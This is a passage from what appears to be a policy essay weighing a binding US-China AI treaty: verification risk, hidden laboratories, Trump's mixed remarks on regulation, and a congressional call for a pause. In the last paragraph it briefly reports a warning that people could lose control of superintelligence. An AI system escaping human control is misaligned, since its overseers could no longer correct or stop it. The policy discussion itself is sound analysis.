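Dodge and Hochberg, like R Street, believe that c is low and A is high. Kissinger and Allison put more weight on R. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people may reasonably sign an agreement that a sceptic with the same opinion of Beijing would reject, so arguing about China's record will not settle their disagreement about R.

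The calculation leaves out the possibility that a bad treaty makes disaster more likely. If China cheated, it might do its most dangerous work in a hidden laboratory with fewer safety checks, and it could not report an accident there through the incident channel without revealing the violation. This risk strengthens the case for inspection, and it means supporters can't assume that any binding agreement is better than none.

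### Trump's refusal

President Trump has rejected international limits on AI more openly than Xi has, though most of these arguments concern whether China would accept one. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He called the technology "almost completely good", but acknowledged that it had some bad elements and needed watching.

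His other remarks were softer. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and at the White House he spoke of "joint guardrails". Frudd also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". The most plausible reading of these statements together is that Trump will accept modest rules agreed between two leaders, but not an international regulator or anything that would lose America its lead. That leaves room for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described, but almost none for a ceiling on training.

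Other American politicians want much more. After Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But she is only one member of the House, and Trump has two years left in office. McGuire and other sceptics can only guess how Beijing would respond to a binding limit until Washington offers one.
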